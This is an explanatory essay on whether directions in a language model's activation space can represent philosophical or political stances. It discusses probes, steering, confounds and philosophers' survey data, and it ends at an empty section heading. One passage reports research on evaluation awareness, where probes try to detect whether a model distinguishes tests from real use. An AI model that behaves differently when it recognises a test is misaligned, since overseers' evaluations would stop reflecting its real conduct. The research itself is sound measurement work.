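# Whether linear directions in activation space can represent abstract philosophical stances

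## What would it mean for a direction to represent a philosophical stance?

A large language model predicts how a text continues by computing long lists of numbers. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of possible lists along which one property of the text changes, such as from English to French or from a gloomy film review to a cheerful one. In the past few years, some have reported such directions for political outlook, moral outlook and belief in machine consciousness.

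Stances are a harder case than languages. A stance is a general philosophical, moral or political position that bears on many separate questions. People who share one also tend to write about the same subjects, in a similar tone, and to cite the same authors. A direction that separates their texts from everyone else's could therefore track the stance, or it could track the subjects, tone or citations. To find out which, a researcher must first decide what it would mean for the direction to represent the stance.

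### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number from its vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "cat", which might become token 1777. The model then replaces each number with a vector, an ordered list of numbers learned in training, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. This running total is the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is an activation, which one can treat as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. After the last layer, the model compares the activation with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, turns the results into probabilities and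 picks the next token.

A direction is a fixed vector in activation space. An activation's position along it is a single number: scale the direction to length 1, multiply the two lists coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products. Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose a researcher runs a model over texts that defend moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and over texts that reject it. The average activation is (5, 3) for the realist texts and (1, 0) for the others. Subtracting one average from the other gives the mean difference, (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the direction of length 1 is (0.8, 0.6). A new text with activation (2, 4) then has the position

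2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.0

The realist average on the same scale is 5.8 and the anti-realist average is 0.8, so the new text, at 4.0, falls on the realist side of the midpoint, 3.3. A text with activation (5, 0) also has the position 4.0, even though the two activations are five units apart. The direction can't be used to distinguish them, because a position along a line leaves out any difference at right angles to it.

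A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. The researcher fits the weights to labelled examples, whereas the mean difference is calculated directly from two averages, so the two methods can give different directions for the same texts. Both methods only read the activation, whereas in steering the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to it while the model runs and observes the effect on the output. For example, adding twice the realism direction to (2, 4) gives (3.6, 5.2), whose position along that direction is 6.0, and the later layers use this new activation as their input.

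Steering usually changes more than one thing. Suppose the first coordinate tracks how academic a text's register is, meaning its vocabulary, tone and manner rather than what it asserts. The same push also moves the point along this coordinate, by an amount that depends on the cosine similarity between the two directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when directions point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they are opposite. Here it is 0.8, so the push raises the register coordinate by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Real models show the same pattern in their behaviour. According to *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along one axis of word meaning also changed how models rated words on other axes, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the axes. A change in something other than the concept the researcher targeted is called an off-target effect.

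Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied the recipe to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers found the main axes of variation in activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and removed those from the vectors. Steering with the "blissful" vector then raised the model's preference for an activity by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The researchers still expect that some confounds from the stories remain. Isolating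 a stance is even harder, because a character can be afraid in a story on any of a hundred topics, but there are few topics on which a panpsychist, who thinks that consciousness is present in all matter, writes differently from other people.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions. Its modern form goes back to 2013, when researchers found that in some models the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The name caught on much later. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

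*The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all the features they use as directions. A feature here is any property or relation that a researcher tries to measure or change. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, since finding many features that are directions does not show that all of them are. The strong form also faces counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

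Neither form settles much about stances. The strong form implies that every stance a model uses has a direction, but it is almost certainly false. The weak form could be true even if models had directions for sentiment and grammatical number but none for any philosophical position. It is also very hard to refute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a defender can respond to any failed search by saying that the feature was not one of the "some" that are represented linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a network can store as directions and read off linearly can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, so lack of room is no objection to stance directions. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces them.

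Lee and colleagues argue that such a question has a definite meaning only once the researcher has named four things: the model, the location inside it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. A model linearly represents feature f at a given location, over dataset D, if some set of weights W and some constant b satisfy

average over x in D of loss( W·a(x) + b, f(x) ) ≤ ε

Here a(x) is the activation for text x at that location, f(x) is the correct label, the loss measures how wrong the prediction is, and ε is the largest acceptable error. Changing any of the four creates a new claim that needs its own evidence.

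The survey's examples show how much results can depend on the definition of the feature, the dataset and the layer. One team trained probes on a small model of the board game Othello. When the probes had to tell black pieces from white ones, they reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, and the model seemed not to represent the board linearly. Redefining the feature as "my piece" against "your piece" raised accuracy to 99%. A well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one test of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Probing and steering for features such as political perspective work best in a model's middle layers.

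A stance can be defined in even more ways than an Othello piece. "Libertarian" can label the party a speaker belongs to, the tradition an essay cites, or the answer somebody gives on inheritance tax. Because these are different features, a direction for one is no evidence of a direction for another. It may also matter that "agrees with the person I am talking to" is often a simpler property for a model to represent than "left-wing", much as "my piece" was simpler than "black". Researchers would have to test both definitions to rule that out. Of the findings that Lee and colleagues tabulate, only a direction for liberal versus conservative perspective, in three models of about seven billion parameters each, comes close to a stance.

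### Three meanings of "linear representation"

Suppose the researcher has fixed all four. The word "represent" remains ambiguous, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found at least three uses of it in the literature:

- **Subspace.** The differences between matched pairs all lie along one line: "woman" minus "man" is parallel to "queen" minus "king".
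- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read off the probability that the concept applies.
- **Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts as they were.

Park and colleagues define a concept as a factor of variation that one can change in isolation. Two concepts are "causally separable" if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. For such concepts, Park and colleagues prove that the matched-pair version is connected to both probing and steering, and that the versions coincide if one measures angles in the right way.

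At the last layer, one can stretch the activation space and shrink the stored token vectors to compensate, without changing the model's output. If the first coordinate in the example above grows tenfold, the realism direction (4, 3) becomes (40, 3), and its cosine similarity with the register direction rises from 0.8 to 0.997. A raw cosine similarity between two stance directions is therefore weak evidence of how the model relates the two stances. Park and colleagues propose a way of measuring angles that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Lee and colleagues object that the proofs cover only the last layer, while most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle ones, and that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions.

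*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) also distinguishes displacements from readouts, which are different mathematical objects even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Under the same tenfold stretch, the first coordinate of a mean difference, which is a displacement, is multiplied by ten. The corresponding weight of a probe, which is a readout, must be divided by ten for the probe to give the same answers. A study that fits a probe and then steers with its weights therefore assumes that a readout can serve as a displacement, and that assumption needs its own support.

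The first obstacle to applying this to a stance is the need for matched pairs. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" differ by one word, which changes only the gender. No such swap exists for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Replacing "utilitarian" with "Kantian" changes only the label, so a writer who wants to change the stance has to change the verdicts and the reasons for them, which also changes much of the wording. Without clean pairs, a researcher has to use ordinary texts, where other features can vary along with the stance. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could absorb information about gender.

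Philosophical stances also rarely come in opposed pairs. Utilitarianism competes with Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and several others, and the mean difference between utilitarian and Kantian texts may not resemble the one between utilitarian texts and all the rest. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal, and to sets of alternatives, which they represent as the corners of a solid shape. They tested it on more than 900 concepts from a dictionary database. This offers a way to state the claim for several competing stances, but it doesn't establish that models represent rival moral theories the way they represent kinds of animal.

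### Four things a direction might track

Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it. A probe shows that information about a feature is present in the activation, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. This distinction is too coarse for stances, because the information could concern at least four different things.

The direction may track whether a text is *about* the stance, in which case an encyclopedia entry on utilitarianism and an attack on it would both score high. It could even track a single word. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, observe that the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral subject, asks for a judgment of conduct and contains the word "morally". When they wrote prompts that varied these properties separately, the learned features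 that had seemed to mark out moral prompts responded mostly to the word, although the models' activations also carried information about the kind of norm at stake. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the general problem with a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, which might be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

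A direction may instead track that the *author* holds the stance. For example, a letter to a newspaper might compare road schemes by lives saved per dollar without mentioning a moral theory. A model predicts the letter's next sentence better if its activations represent the writer's outlook, but that outlook need not affect what the model would answer for itself. Experiments with stories about false beliefs suggest that models can represent such viewpoints separately. In the standard example, someone moves Maxi's chocolate to another cupboard while Maxi is out, so the reader knows where it is but Maxi does not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which researchers used linear probes on two seven-billion-parameter models to decode separately what the character believes and what the reader knows. Follow-up work found that the decoded reader's view was rather stable, while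 the character's decoded belief shifted with irrelevant changes of wording. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar separation in models that process images as well as text.

When the model writes the text, a direction may track that the model is *imitating* someone who holds the stance. This may happen with a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a committed utilitarian. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model a scripted debate in which two copies of a language model argue over whether they are conscious. A direction they had fitted to separate factual from non-factual answers swung back and forth on questions about consciousness, depending on whose turn it was. They interpreted this as role-play, not a change of belief.

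Finally, the model's own answers may depend on the stance. To show this, a researcher would have to alter the direction in a model with no assigned role, ask it questions that do not name the stance, and find that its answers shift as the stance implies. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the AI assistant that users talk to as a character that the model writes, much as a novelist would. If they are right, the model's own answers are those of its default character, and the difference between imitating a stance and relying on it is one of degree. It depends on how far the pattern persists when nobody asks for it and how easily a conversation dislodges it. None of this requires deciding whether models have minds. Chalmers suggests a broad category of belief-like and goal-like states that could apply even to a thermostat, which represents one temperature and aims at another.

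Most datasets don't separate the four readings. Essays by utilitarians are usually also about utilitarianism, and a persona prompt names the stance the model is supposed to adopt. Even if a probe distinguishes such texts from others with perfect accuracy, any of the four readings could still be correct.

### Rival hypotheses

Even with the target settled, a model could carry information about a stance in several ways, and they lead to different experimental results.

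One hypothesis is that the model has a single direction for the stance, whatever the subject. A probe fitted to texts about taxation should then work on texts about prisons or animal welfare. Steering harder along the direction should produce a stronger version of the stance, and it should shift answers on many issues together without changing their tone or subject. Braun lists stability across contexts, graded strength and independence from other directions as separate properties that a direction may have or lack, so the hypothesis can be partly true.

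On the *bundle of correlates* hypothesis, the direction is a mixture of the topics, register, sources and group identities that accompany the stance in text. Suppose the realist texts in the earlier example were journal articles and the others were forum posts, so that the first coordinate reflects register and only the second reflects realism. The mean difference (4, 3) then contains more register than realism, but still keeps the two averages well apart. A journal article against realism, at (5, 0), has position 4.0 along this direction and is classified as realist, while a forum post in favour of realism, at (1, 3), has position 2.6 and is classified as anti-realist. If the hypothesis is correct, we should see these errors whenever register and stance are crossed, and steering should change the manner of an answer at least as much as its content.

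A model may represent what people call one stance as several separate directions, such as one for economic conservatism and another for social conservatism. Probes fitted to different groups of issues would then point in different directions and transfer poorly between groups, and steering along one direction would change the model's stance only on the issues in that group. The representation would still be linear, because a linear feature can occupy a plane or a larger subspace, as Yao and colleagues note.

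A worldview is a set of stances on different subjects that people tend to hold together. A model may represent it through the relations among many concepts' directions instead of through a single direction. For example, "tax" might lie nearer to "theft" when a model reads or imitates a libertarian than when it reads or imitates a social democrat, and the angles and distances among many other concepts would shift too. Simple steering should then fall short. Adding the same vector v to two activations a and b leaves their difference unchanged, since (a + v) − (b + v) = a − b, so any rearrangement would have to come from later layers.

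*No stable encoding.* A direction may separate the stance from its rivals in one context and fail or reverse in the next. The main evidence for this comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who fitted a direction for factual answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They included examples in which the user had told the model to answer everything backwards, so that the direction would not merely follow the model's behaviour. They then replayed a published conversation about machine consciousness. The direction held up on general science questions but reversed on questions such as whether the model has subjective experience, where the model's accuracy, by the researchers' key, fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. The shifts were much weaker after stories that were plainly fiction, which fits the idea that they came from a change in the role the model was playing. In other tests, steering along one direction had opposite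 effects at different points in a conversation. If a stance has no stable encoding, both probe scores and steering should show reversals like these. The evidence is only suggestive, since the team tested few conversations and its directions were for factuality and ethics, not for a worldview.

More than one of these hypotheses can hold in the same model. The model might have a single direction for the author's politics, only a bundle of correlates behind a persona, and nothing stable behind the answers it gives when no one has assigned it a persona.

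## What makes a stance one thing and not a list of opinions?

These hypotheses differ on how a model encodes a stance, but most assume that something unifies the opinions in it. Someone who doubts that electrons exist, distrusts talk of moral facts and avoids theology may hold three unrelated opinions or may be applying one principle three times. If the opinions are unrelated, a model can still learn that they tend to occur together, but there is no principle for it to learn. Philosophers and political scientists have proposed several things that could unify a stance, and a researcher would have to look for each differently.

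### Stances as policies

The simplest proposal is that a stance is a belief in one general claim. Utilitarianism fits this proposal, since we can state it in a sentence and derive verdicts about particular acts from it. In *The Empirical Stance* (2002), Bas van Fraassen argued that empiricism, the tradition that ties knowledge to experience, does not. The belief that experience is the only source of knowledge about the world is a claim about the world that experience could not establish, so an empiricist who holds it does what empiricists criticise metaphysicians for doing. Empiricists have also not shared one thesis through history. The early modern empiricists denied that people have innate ideas, while the logical empiricists of the twentieth century wanted to systematise scientific knowledge.

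Van Fraassen concluded that a philosophical position can consist of attitudes, values and commitments, with beliefs only a part of it. In *Stance relativism* (2004), Chakravartty describes such a position, or stance, as a policy for forming beliefs. Metaphysicians accept demands to explain what we observe by things that underlie it, and they respond by postulating such things. Empiricists reject both the demands and the answers. If asked what all red things have in common, a metaphysician may postulate a universal, redness, that they share. An empiricist replies that they are red and that this needs no deeper explanation.

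A stance can be understood as a policy, which is neither true nor false and can produce different beliefs at different times. Van Fraassen treats physicalism, usually defined as the belief that everything is physical, as a habit of deferring to basic science about what exists. A physicalist in 1890 and one today could then share a stance while disagreeing about what matter is made of. A list of accepted statements may therefore be the wrong target for a probe. The stance would show up in how a text handles demands for explanation, whether about colour, electrons or morality.

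The main objection is that this account leads to relativism. Van Fraassen counts a stance as rational if it involves no logical contradiction and no set of probabilities that would commit its holder to bets that are certain to lose. Many incompatible stances pass this test, so the choice among them depends on a person's values. Chakravartty argues that this leaves empiricists with no case against metaphysics that a fair-minded metaphysician would have to answer. Van Fraassen denies that his view is relativist. Chakravartty thinks it is, but he defends it by arguing that relativism about stances need not end debate, because it separates disagreements that argument could settle from those it could not.

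This dispute is about whether anyone can show a stance to be mistaken. It does not affect whether a stance is one thing, since a policy can be a single policy even if nobody is obliged to adopt it. Another objection bears more directly on what a model would have to encode. Van Fraassen claims that empiricism refutes itself if it is a thesis, and Bozzo argues in *On What Empiricism Cannot Be* that this claim begs the question. If Bozzo is right, empiricism may be an ordinary belief. Whether it is a belief or a stance, its unity would come from something general that a person applies to many subjects, and a researcher could look for signs of that.

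### Opinions that predict one another

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) defines a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes bound together by "constraint", a term it uses in two senses. Static constraint is how well one can predict a person's other opinions from one of them. For example, an American who opposed expanding Social Security in the 1950s probably also opposed steeply progressive taxes. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one opinion would force the person to change another.

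Converse thought that constraint has logical, psychological and social sources, and that logic is the least important. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a better budget balance. Yet Americans who favoured more welfare services were also more insistent on cutting taxes, because people notice a contradiction only when they think about the opinions together. In an experiment Converse describes, a psychologist scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students. When the students filled it in again a week later, their answers were measurably more consistent, although nobody had pointed out the connections.

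Psychological constraint comes from a few general attitudes to people and society that seem to their holders to imply many specific opinions. Converse's example is the belief in the survival of the fittest, which social Darwinists applied to one policy after another. Moral Foundations Theory is a similar, later proposal that traces moral disagreements to the weight people give to concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. General attitudes imply specific opinions less strictly than their holders think. For example, the Shakers were a religious community that withdrew from the world much as the Amish did, but they prized technology and built a forerunner of the washing machine.

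Social constraint has two forms. People in the same position in society share interests and information, so their opinions correlate, and they may develop arguments for the combination afterwards. Opinions also spread in what Converse calls "packages". A small number of people put a belief system together, and everyone else learns that its parts belong together. Learning *what* goes with what is much easier than learning *why*. Converse expected most Americans of his time to know that communists were atheists, but he doubted that more than a quarter would try to explain the connection. An opinion can also stay the same while the package around it changes. The American temperance movement, which Converse's readers associated with small-town Republicans, had important allies on the urban left some eighty years earlier.

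One man in his interviews called himself a strong socialist because socialists stood up for working people against the rich. Asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, he said firmly that it should. He had learned which group he belonged to but not what its principles implied for a question that was new to him.

To measure constraint, Converse put similar questions to candidates for the US Congress and to a sample of the electorate in 1958. He measured association on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match, and averaged it over pairs of questions:

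| Pair of questions | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Some links between opinions ran in opposite directions for candidates and the public. Candidates who favoured federal aid to schools tended to favour involvement abroad, while members of the public who favoured such aid tended slightly to oppose involvement. In interviews from 1956, only about 2.5% of people relied on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative when they judged parties and candidates. Political scientists have since disputed how little the public knows and how little it uses general principles, so these numbers are better evidence of the gap between candidates and the public in the 1950s than of how voters think today.

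In training, a language model learns something close to Converse's static constraint, because knowing which opinions go together helps it predict text, regardless of why they do. People who write columns, manifestos and essays also resemble Converse's candidates more than they resemble the public, so training text probably contains more constraint than the population's opinions do. One should therefore expect to find a direction that predicts many political opinions at once, even if no principle unites them.

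### Ideologies as arrangements of concepts

For both van Fraassen and Converse, two people can mean the same thing by a word and differ only in what they do with it or believe about it. The political theorist Michael Freeden thinks the difference is in the concepts themselves. As Asghari and Biały summarise his view in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, an ideology is a network of concepts, each understood in a specific way, with some more central than others. Freedom and progress are central to liberalism, while tradition and gradual change are central to conservatism.

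In such a network, concepts get part of their meaning from their neighbours. Asghari and Biały use as examples John Rawls and Robert Nozick, American philosophers who both wrote about liberty and justice. Rawls connected justice to what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, so inequalities have to benefit those who are worst off. Nozick connected it to how people acquired and exchanged their property, so any inequality can be just if nobody's rights were violated in the process. Both could accept "A just society protects liberty" but disagree about whether a tax on the rich protects or violates it. Some philosophers go further and hold that every concept depends on the inferences it takes part in.

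Asghari and Biały tested whether models could use these networks in an unfamiliar case. They described a world of sentient geometric shapes in which shapes with fewer angles find it easier to join the Highest Council, and no shape can choose how many angles it has. They asked seven models what Rawls or Nozick would do to make this world just, and graded the answers like student essays. One model showed a sophisticated grasp of the theories, while others gave confused or generic answers. A good answer is some evidence that a model can apply a theory and not just repeat it, but not that it holds the theory. Asghari and Biały also infer that a model must contain several incompatible maps of this kind, since it can write for people who contradict one another. They acknowledge that graded answers are only partial evidence of such maps, and that researchers would also have to examine the models'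 internal representations.

If Freeden is right, counting shared opinions can miss what makes an ideology distinctive. Two writers might endorse the same ten sentences but connect the concepts differently, and the difference would become visible only when they drew conclusions from those sentences.

### How far philosophers' views hang together

Professional philosophers are a good test of how much unity to expect. They spend their careers giving reasons for their views, so principles should shape their opinions more than they shape most people's, and Converse expected experts in any field to show more constraint than the public. In late 2009, Bourget and Chalmers put the 30 questions of the first PhilPapers survey to 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments, and 931 replied (*What Do Philosophers Believe?*, 2013). In 2020, they invited 7,685 philosophers from a wider range of countries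 to take the second survey, and 1,785 responded (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). The second survey had 100 questions, 40 of which went to everyone. Both surveys lean heavily towards the analytic philosophy of the English-speaking world.

The strongest correlation in 2009, 0.56 on a scale from -1 to 1, was between moral realism and cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express beliefs that can be true or false. Bourget and Chalmers illustrate smaller values with the correlation of 0.20 between non-cognitivism and naturalism, roughly the view that philosophy should be continuous with science. 70% of the non-cognitivists were naturalists, compared with 52% of the cognitivists.

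The larger set of questions in 2020 produced some stronger correlations. The surveys measure how often views go together, but one has to look at the content of the views to judge whether logic connects them:

| Pair of views | Correlation, 2020 | Logical connection |
|---|---|---|
| God exists; the universe's physical constants suit life by design | 0.72 | Close, since such a designer would ordinarily count as a god |
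| God exists; abortion is permissible | -0.65 | None without further premises |
| Moral realism; cognitivism | 0.60 | Realism requires cognitivism on the usual definitions, but not the reverse |
| God exists; the mind is physical | -0.52 | None without further premises |
| God exists; people have libertarian free will | 0.45 | None without further premises |

Theism correlates more strongly with views on abortion than moral realism does with cognitivism, even though only the second pair has a direct logical connection. Some philosophers derive their view of abortion from religious premises, and others may have absorbed it from a religious community along with their theism. A correlation can't distinguish between these cases. It also understates some logical connections. For example, a cognitivist may reject realism because they think all moral claims are false.

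Bourget and Chalmers also looked for a few underlying dimensions in the first survey. They used principal component analysis, a method that replaces many answers with a small number of weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible. It gave seven components, and they found labels for five:

- **Anti-naturalism:** theism, libertarian free will, and the views that the mind is not physical and that naturalism is false.
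- **Objectivism/Platonism:** moral realism, cognitivism, objective aesthetic value and the existence of abstract objects such as numbers.
- **Rationalism:** knowledge that does not depend on experience, and truths that hold by virtue of meaning alone.
- **Anti-realism:** doubts about whether science describes reality, and theories that define truth in terms of what people could know.
- **Externalism:** several views on which facts outside a person's mind help to determine what the person thinks or is justified in believing.

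The other two components were harder to interpret. One combined a theory of time, opposition to diverting a runaway trolley from five people to one, and the view that a person dies in a teletransporter, a machine that destroys the body and builds a copy elsewhere. Bourget and Chalmers called the connection between the ethical views and the rest "more mysterious".

All seven components together explained 43% of the variance in the answers, and the five with labels explained 34%. These figures overstate how closely the answers are related. If thirty answers were completely unrelated, each would contribute one thirtieth of the total variance, so any seven components would still explain 7/30, or about 23%. Some of the remaining 57% comes from forcing subtle positions into short labels, and some may reflect views that philosophers hold for excellent reasons that don't depend on their other views.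 In the second survey, Bourget and Chalmers selected the ten answers that best predicted the rest, and these explained only 11.9% of the variance. They found small clusters of related views but no large ones.

It is therefore reasonable to look for a direction for anti-naturalism in a model trained on a lot of philosophy. A direction for a philosopher's whole outlook is less plausible, since even professional philosophers combine answers to these questions in many ways. The components also depend on which questions the survey included, just as a direction depends on which texts a researcher chose.

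### Holding one view without the other

Theism and libertarianism about free will are a useful test case because many philosophers hold both and neither entails the other. Libertarians believe that people have free will but could not have it if earlier events determined every choice. Their main rivals, the compatibilists, think that people can be free even if determinism is true. The correlation between theism and libertarianism was 0.39 in the first survey and 0.45 in the second.

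One explanation is that one view supports the other. Many theists argue that God allows evil because free choice is valuable enough to justify it, and this argument is easier to make if God does not determine people's choices. Another is that students of the philosophy of religion may learn the two views together. In the first survey, specialists in that field were more likely to be theists and more likely to be libertarians.

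Plenty of people hold only one. About 19% of respondents in 2020 favoured each view. If every answer had been a plain yes or no, a correlation of 0.45 would put the share who hold both at

0.19² + 0.45 × 0.19 × 0.81 ≈ 0.105

About 55% of theists would then be libertarians about free will, compared with 10% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because the survey used a five-point scale, but they suggest that a large minority of theists are not libertarians.

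A theist might think that God settles every event in advance and that people are free when they act on their own desires, while an atheist might think that free choices are not determined by anything that came before. A direction for theism should give the theist a high score and the atheist a low one, even when both are writing about free will. A direction for libertarianism, the atheist's view of free will, should do the reverse. If the model has only learned that theism and libertarianism go together, both writers may score near the middle.

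A direction for anti-naturalism would have to reflect people's reasons for their views. Two atheists who believe in free will would give the same answers to survey questions about God and free will. But the one who believes that science can't account for human agency should score high on the direction, while the one who believes that quantum physics leaves enough room for free choice should score low.

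Converse's dynamic sense of constraint suggests another test. A researcher could have a model write as a theist who has always defended libertarianism because it explains why God allows evil, and who now decides that the explanation fails. If the model has learned how the reason connects the two views, the character should become less sure of libertarianism. If it has learned only that theists tend to be libertarians, the character's opinion should not change, because the character is still a theist. This would test what the model has learned about such a person's reasoning, not whether the model itself relies on either view.

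The test cannot show how the views first came together. Converse observed that people often develop arguments for a combination of opinions that began as a social alliance. Because they write those arguments down, a model trained on their texts can learn a real inferential connection between two views, even if the people who first held both did so out of habit.

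## How can a probe succeed without finding the stance?

If a probe sorts texts by stance with 90% accuracy, the activations must contain something that correlates with stance in those texts. That may be the stance itself, but a direction that mostly represents register can reach the same accuracy.

### A stance mixed with its register

Suppose a model encodes moral realism along a direction u and register along a direction v, where u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. Let s be +1 for realist texts and −1 for anti-realist ones, and let r be +1 for academic prose and −1 for casual prose. If register affects the activation three times as strongly as the stance does, the activation is

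a = s·u + 3r·v + noise

Suppose also that half the training texts are realist, half are academic, and s and r have a correlation of 0.8. Then 90% of the texts are either academic and realist or casual and anti-realist. The average of r among the realist texts is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so their average activation is u + 2.4v. The average for the anti-realist texts is −u − 2.4v, and the mean difference is

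2u + 4.8v

Its squared length is 2² + 4.8² = 27.04. Register contributes 4.8² = 23.04 of this, or 85%.

A realist who writes casually has s = +1 and r = −1, so the activation is u − 3v plus noise. Its score along the mean difference is 1 × 2 − 3 × 4.8 = −12.4. The midpoint between the two classes is 0, so the probe classifies the text as anti-realist. The probe also misclassifies the other mismatched texts, but mismatched texts are only 10% of the total, so its accuracy is still about 90%.

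For any correlation ρ, the mean difference is 2u + 6ρv. If we ignore the noise, the results are:

| Correlation of stance and register | Mean difference | Register's share of squared length | Accuracy on texts like the training texts | Accuracy on mismatched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2u | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2u + 0.6v | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2u + 3v | 69% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 2u + 4.8v | 85% | 90% | 0% |
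| 1 | 2u + 6v | 90% | 100% | No such texts in training; 0% on new ones |

Between 0.5 and 1, accuracy on familiar texts rises while the direction gets worse. Because register is so strong in this example, any correlation above 1/9 puts the mismatched texts on the wrong side.

A fitted linear probe can do better than the mean difference because it can give less weight to a coordinate that varies a lot within each class. With linear discriminant analysis, a standard method of this kind, the average mismatched text lands on the correct side if the noise has a standard deviation below about 0.72 in each direction. But this depends on the 10% of texts that are mismatched. If every realist text in the collection is academic and every anti-realist text is casual, the labels don't distinguish u from v.

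Changing the texts is a more reliable solution. If half the texts for each stance are academic and half are casual, the average of r is zero in both classes and the mean difference is 2u. Register still affects every activation three times as much as the stance does, but it cancels out of the mean difference.

### Crossing the stance with everything else

Register is only one of the things that accompany a stance, so a researcher would need to balance the others too. In a fully crossed design, the texts express every stance on every topic, in every register and from every kind of author. Two stances, six topics, three registers and four kinds of author make 144 combinations, with the same number of texts in each. One combination might be a priest defending moral realism in a chat message about cruelty to animals. The collection should also include texts that explain a stance neutrally or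 quote it to attack it. Without them, the researcher could not tell a direction for the subject of moral realism from a direction for endorsing it.

A probe that trains and tests on the same topics, as it does in a random split, may also succeed by learning only that realists who write about slavery tend to mention abolitionists. Holding out whole topics, registers and prompt wordings for testing is better. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applied this principle to a different problem, detecting whether a human or an AI wrote a text, and kept all versions of each source text on the same side of the split so that the probe could not succeed by recognising the topic.

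Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows how much crossing purpose with layout can change a probe's results. To study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, researchers had usually trained probes to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova trained such a probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, then used another model to rewrite chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests and missed every test prompt in conversational form. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe seems to have tracked layout rather than tone. A new probe trained on all four combinations of purpose and layout misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised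 all the conversational test prompts.

The new probe may still not have found the difference in purpose. All the ordinary-use prompts came from one collection of chats, and all the conversational test prompts came from a different dataset. Because a crossed design balances only the factors the researcher thought of, the probe could have learned to tell the two sources apart, and Devbunova's random split would not have revealed this.

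Minimal pairs control more factors at once. In a typical recipe, from *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an AI agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that are identical except for the word that carries the concept, then computes the mean difference. This holds topic, length and grammar constant, but the direction may still track the word that changed. Although most philosophical stances don't allow a one-word swap, one can get close for a single claim:

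- "Slavery was wrong even where everyone approved of it."
- "Slavery was not wrong where everyone approved of it."

If only the sentence that conflicts with moral realism contains "not", a probe can separate the pair by detecting negation. A pair such as "Slavery did not become acceptable because everyone approved of it" and "Slavery became acceptable because everyone approved of it" puts the negation on the realist side. Using equal numbers of both kinds of pair removes this cue, just as balancing the texts for register removes that one. The pairs can therefore rule out negation as the explanation, but they can't show that the direction represents a general position, because each sentence states a verdict outright and people often express a stance through the reasons they give.

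### What baselines and control tasks can rule out

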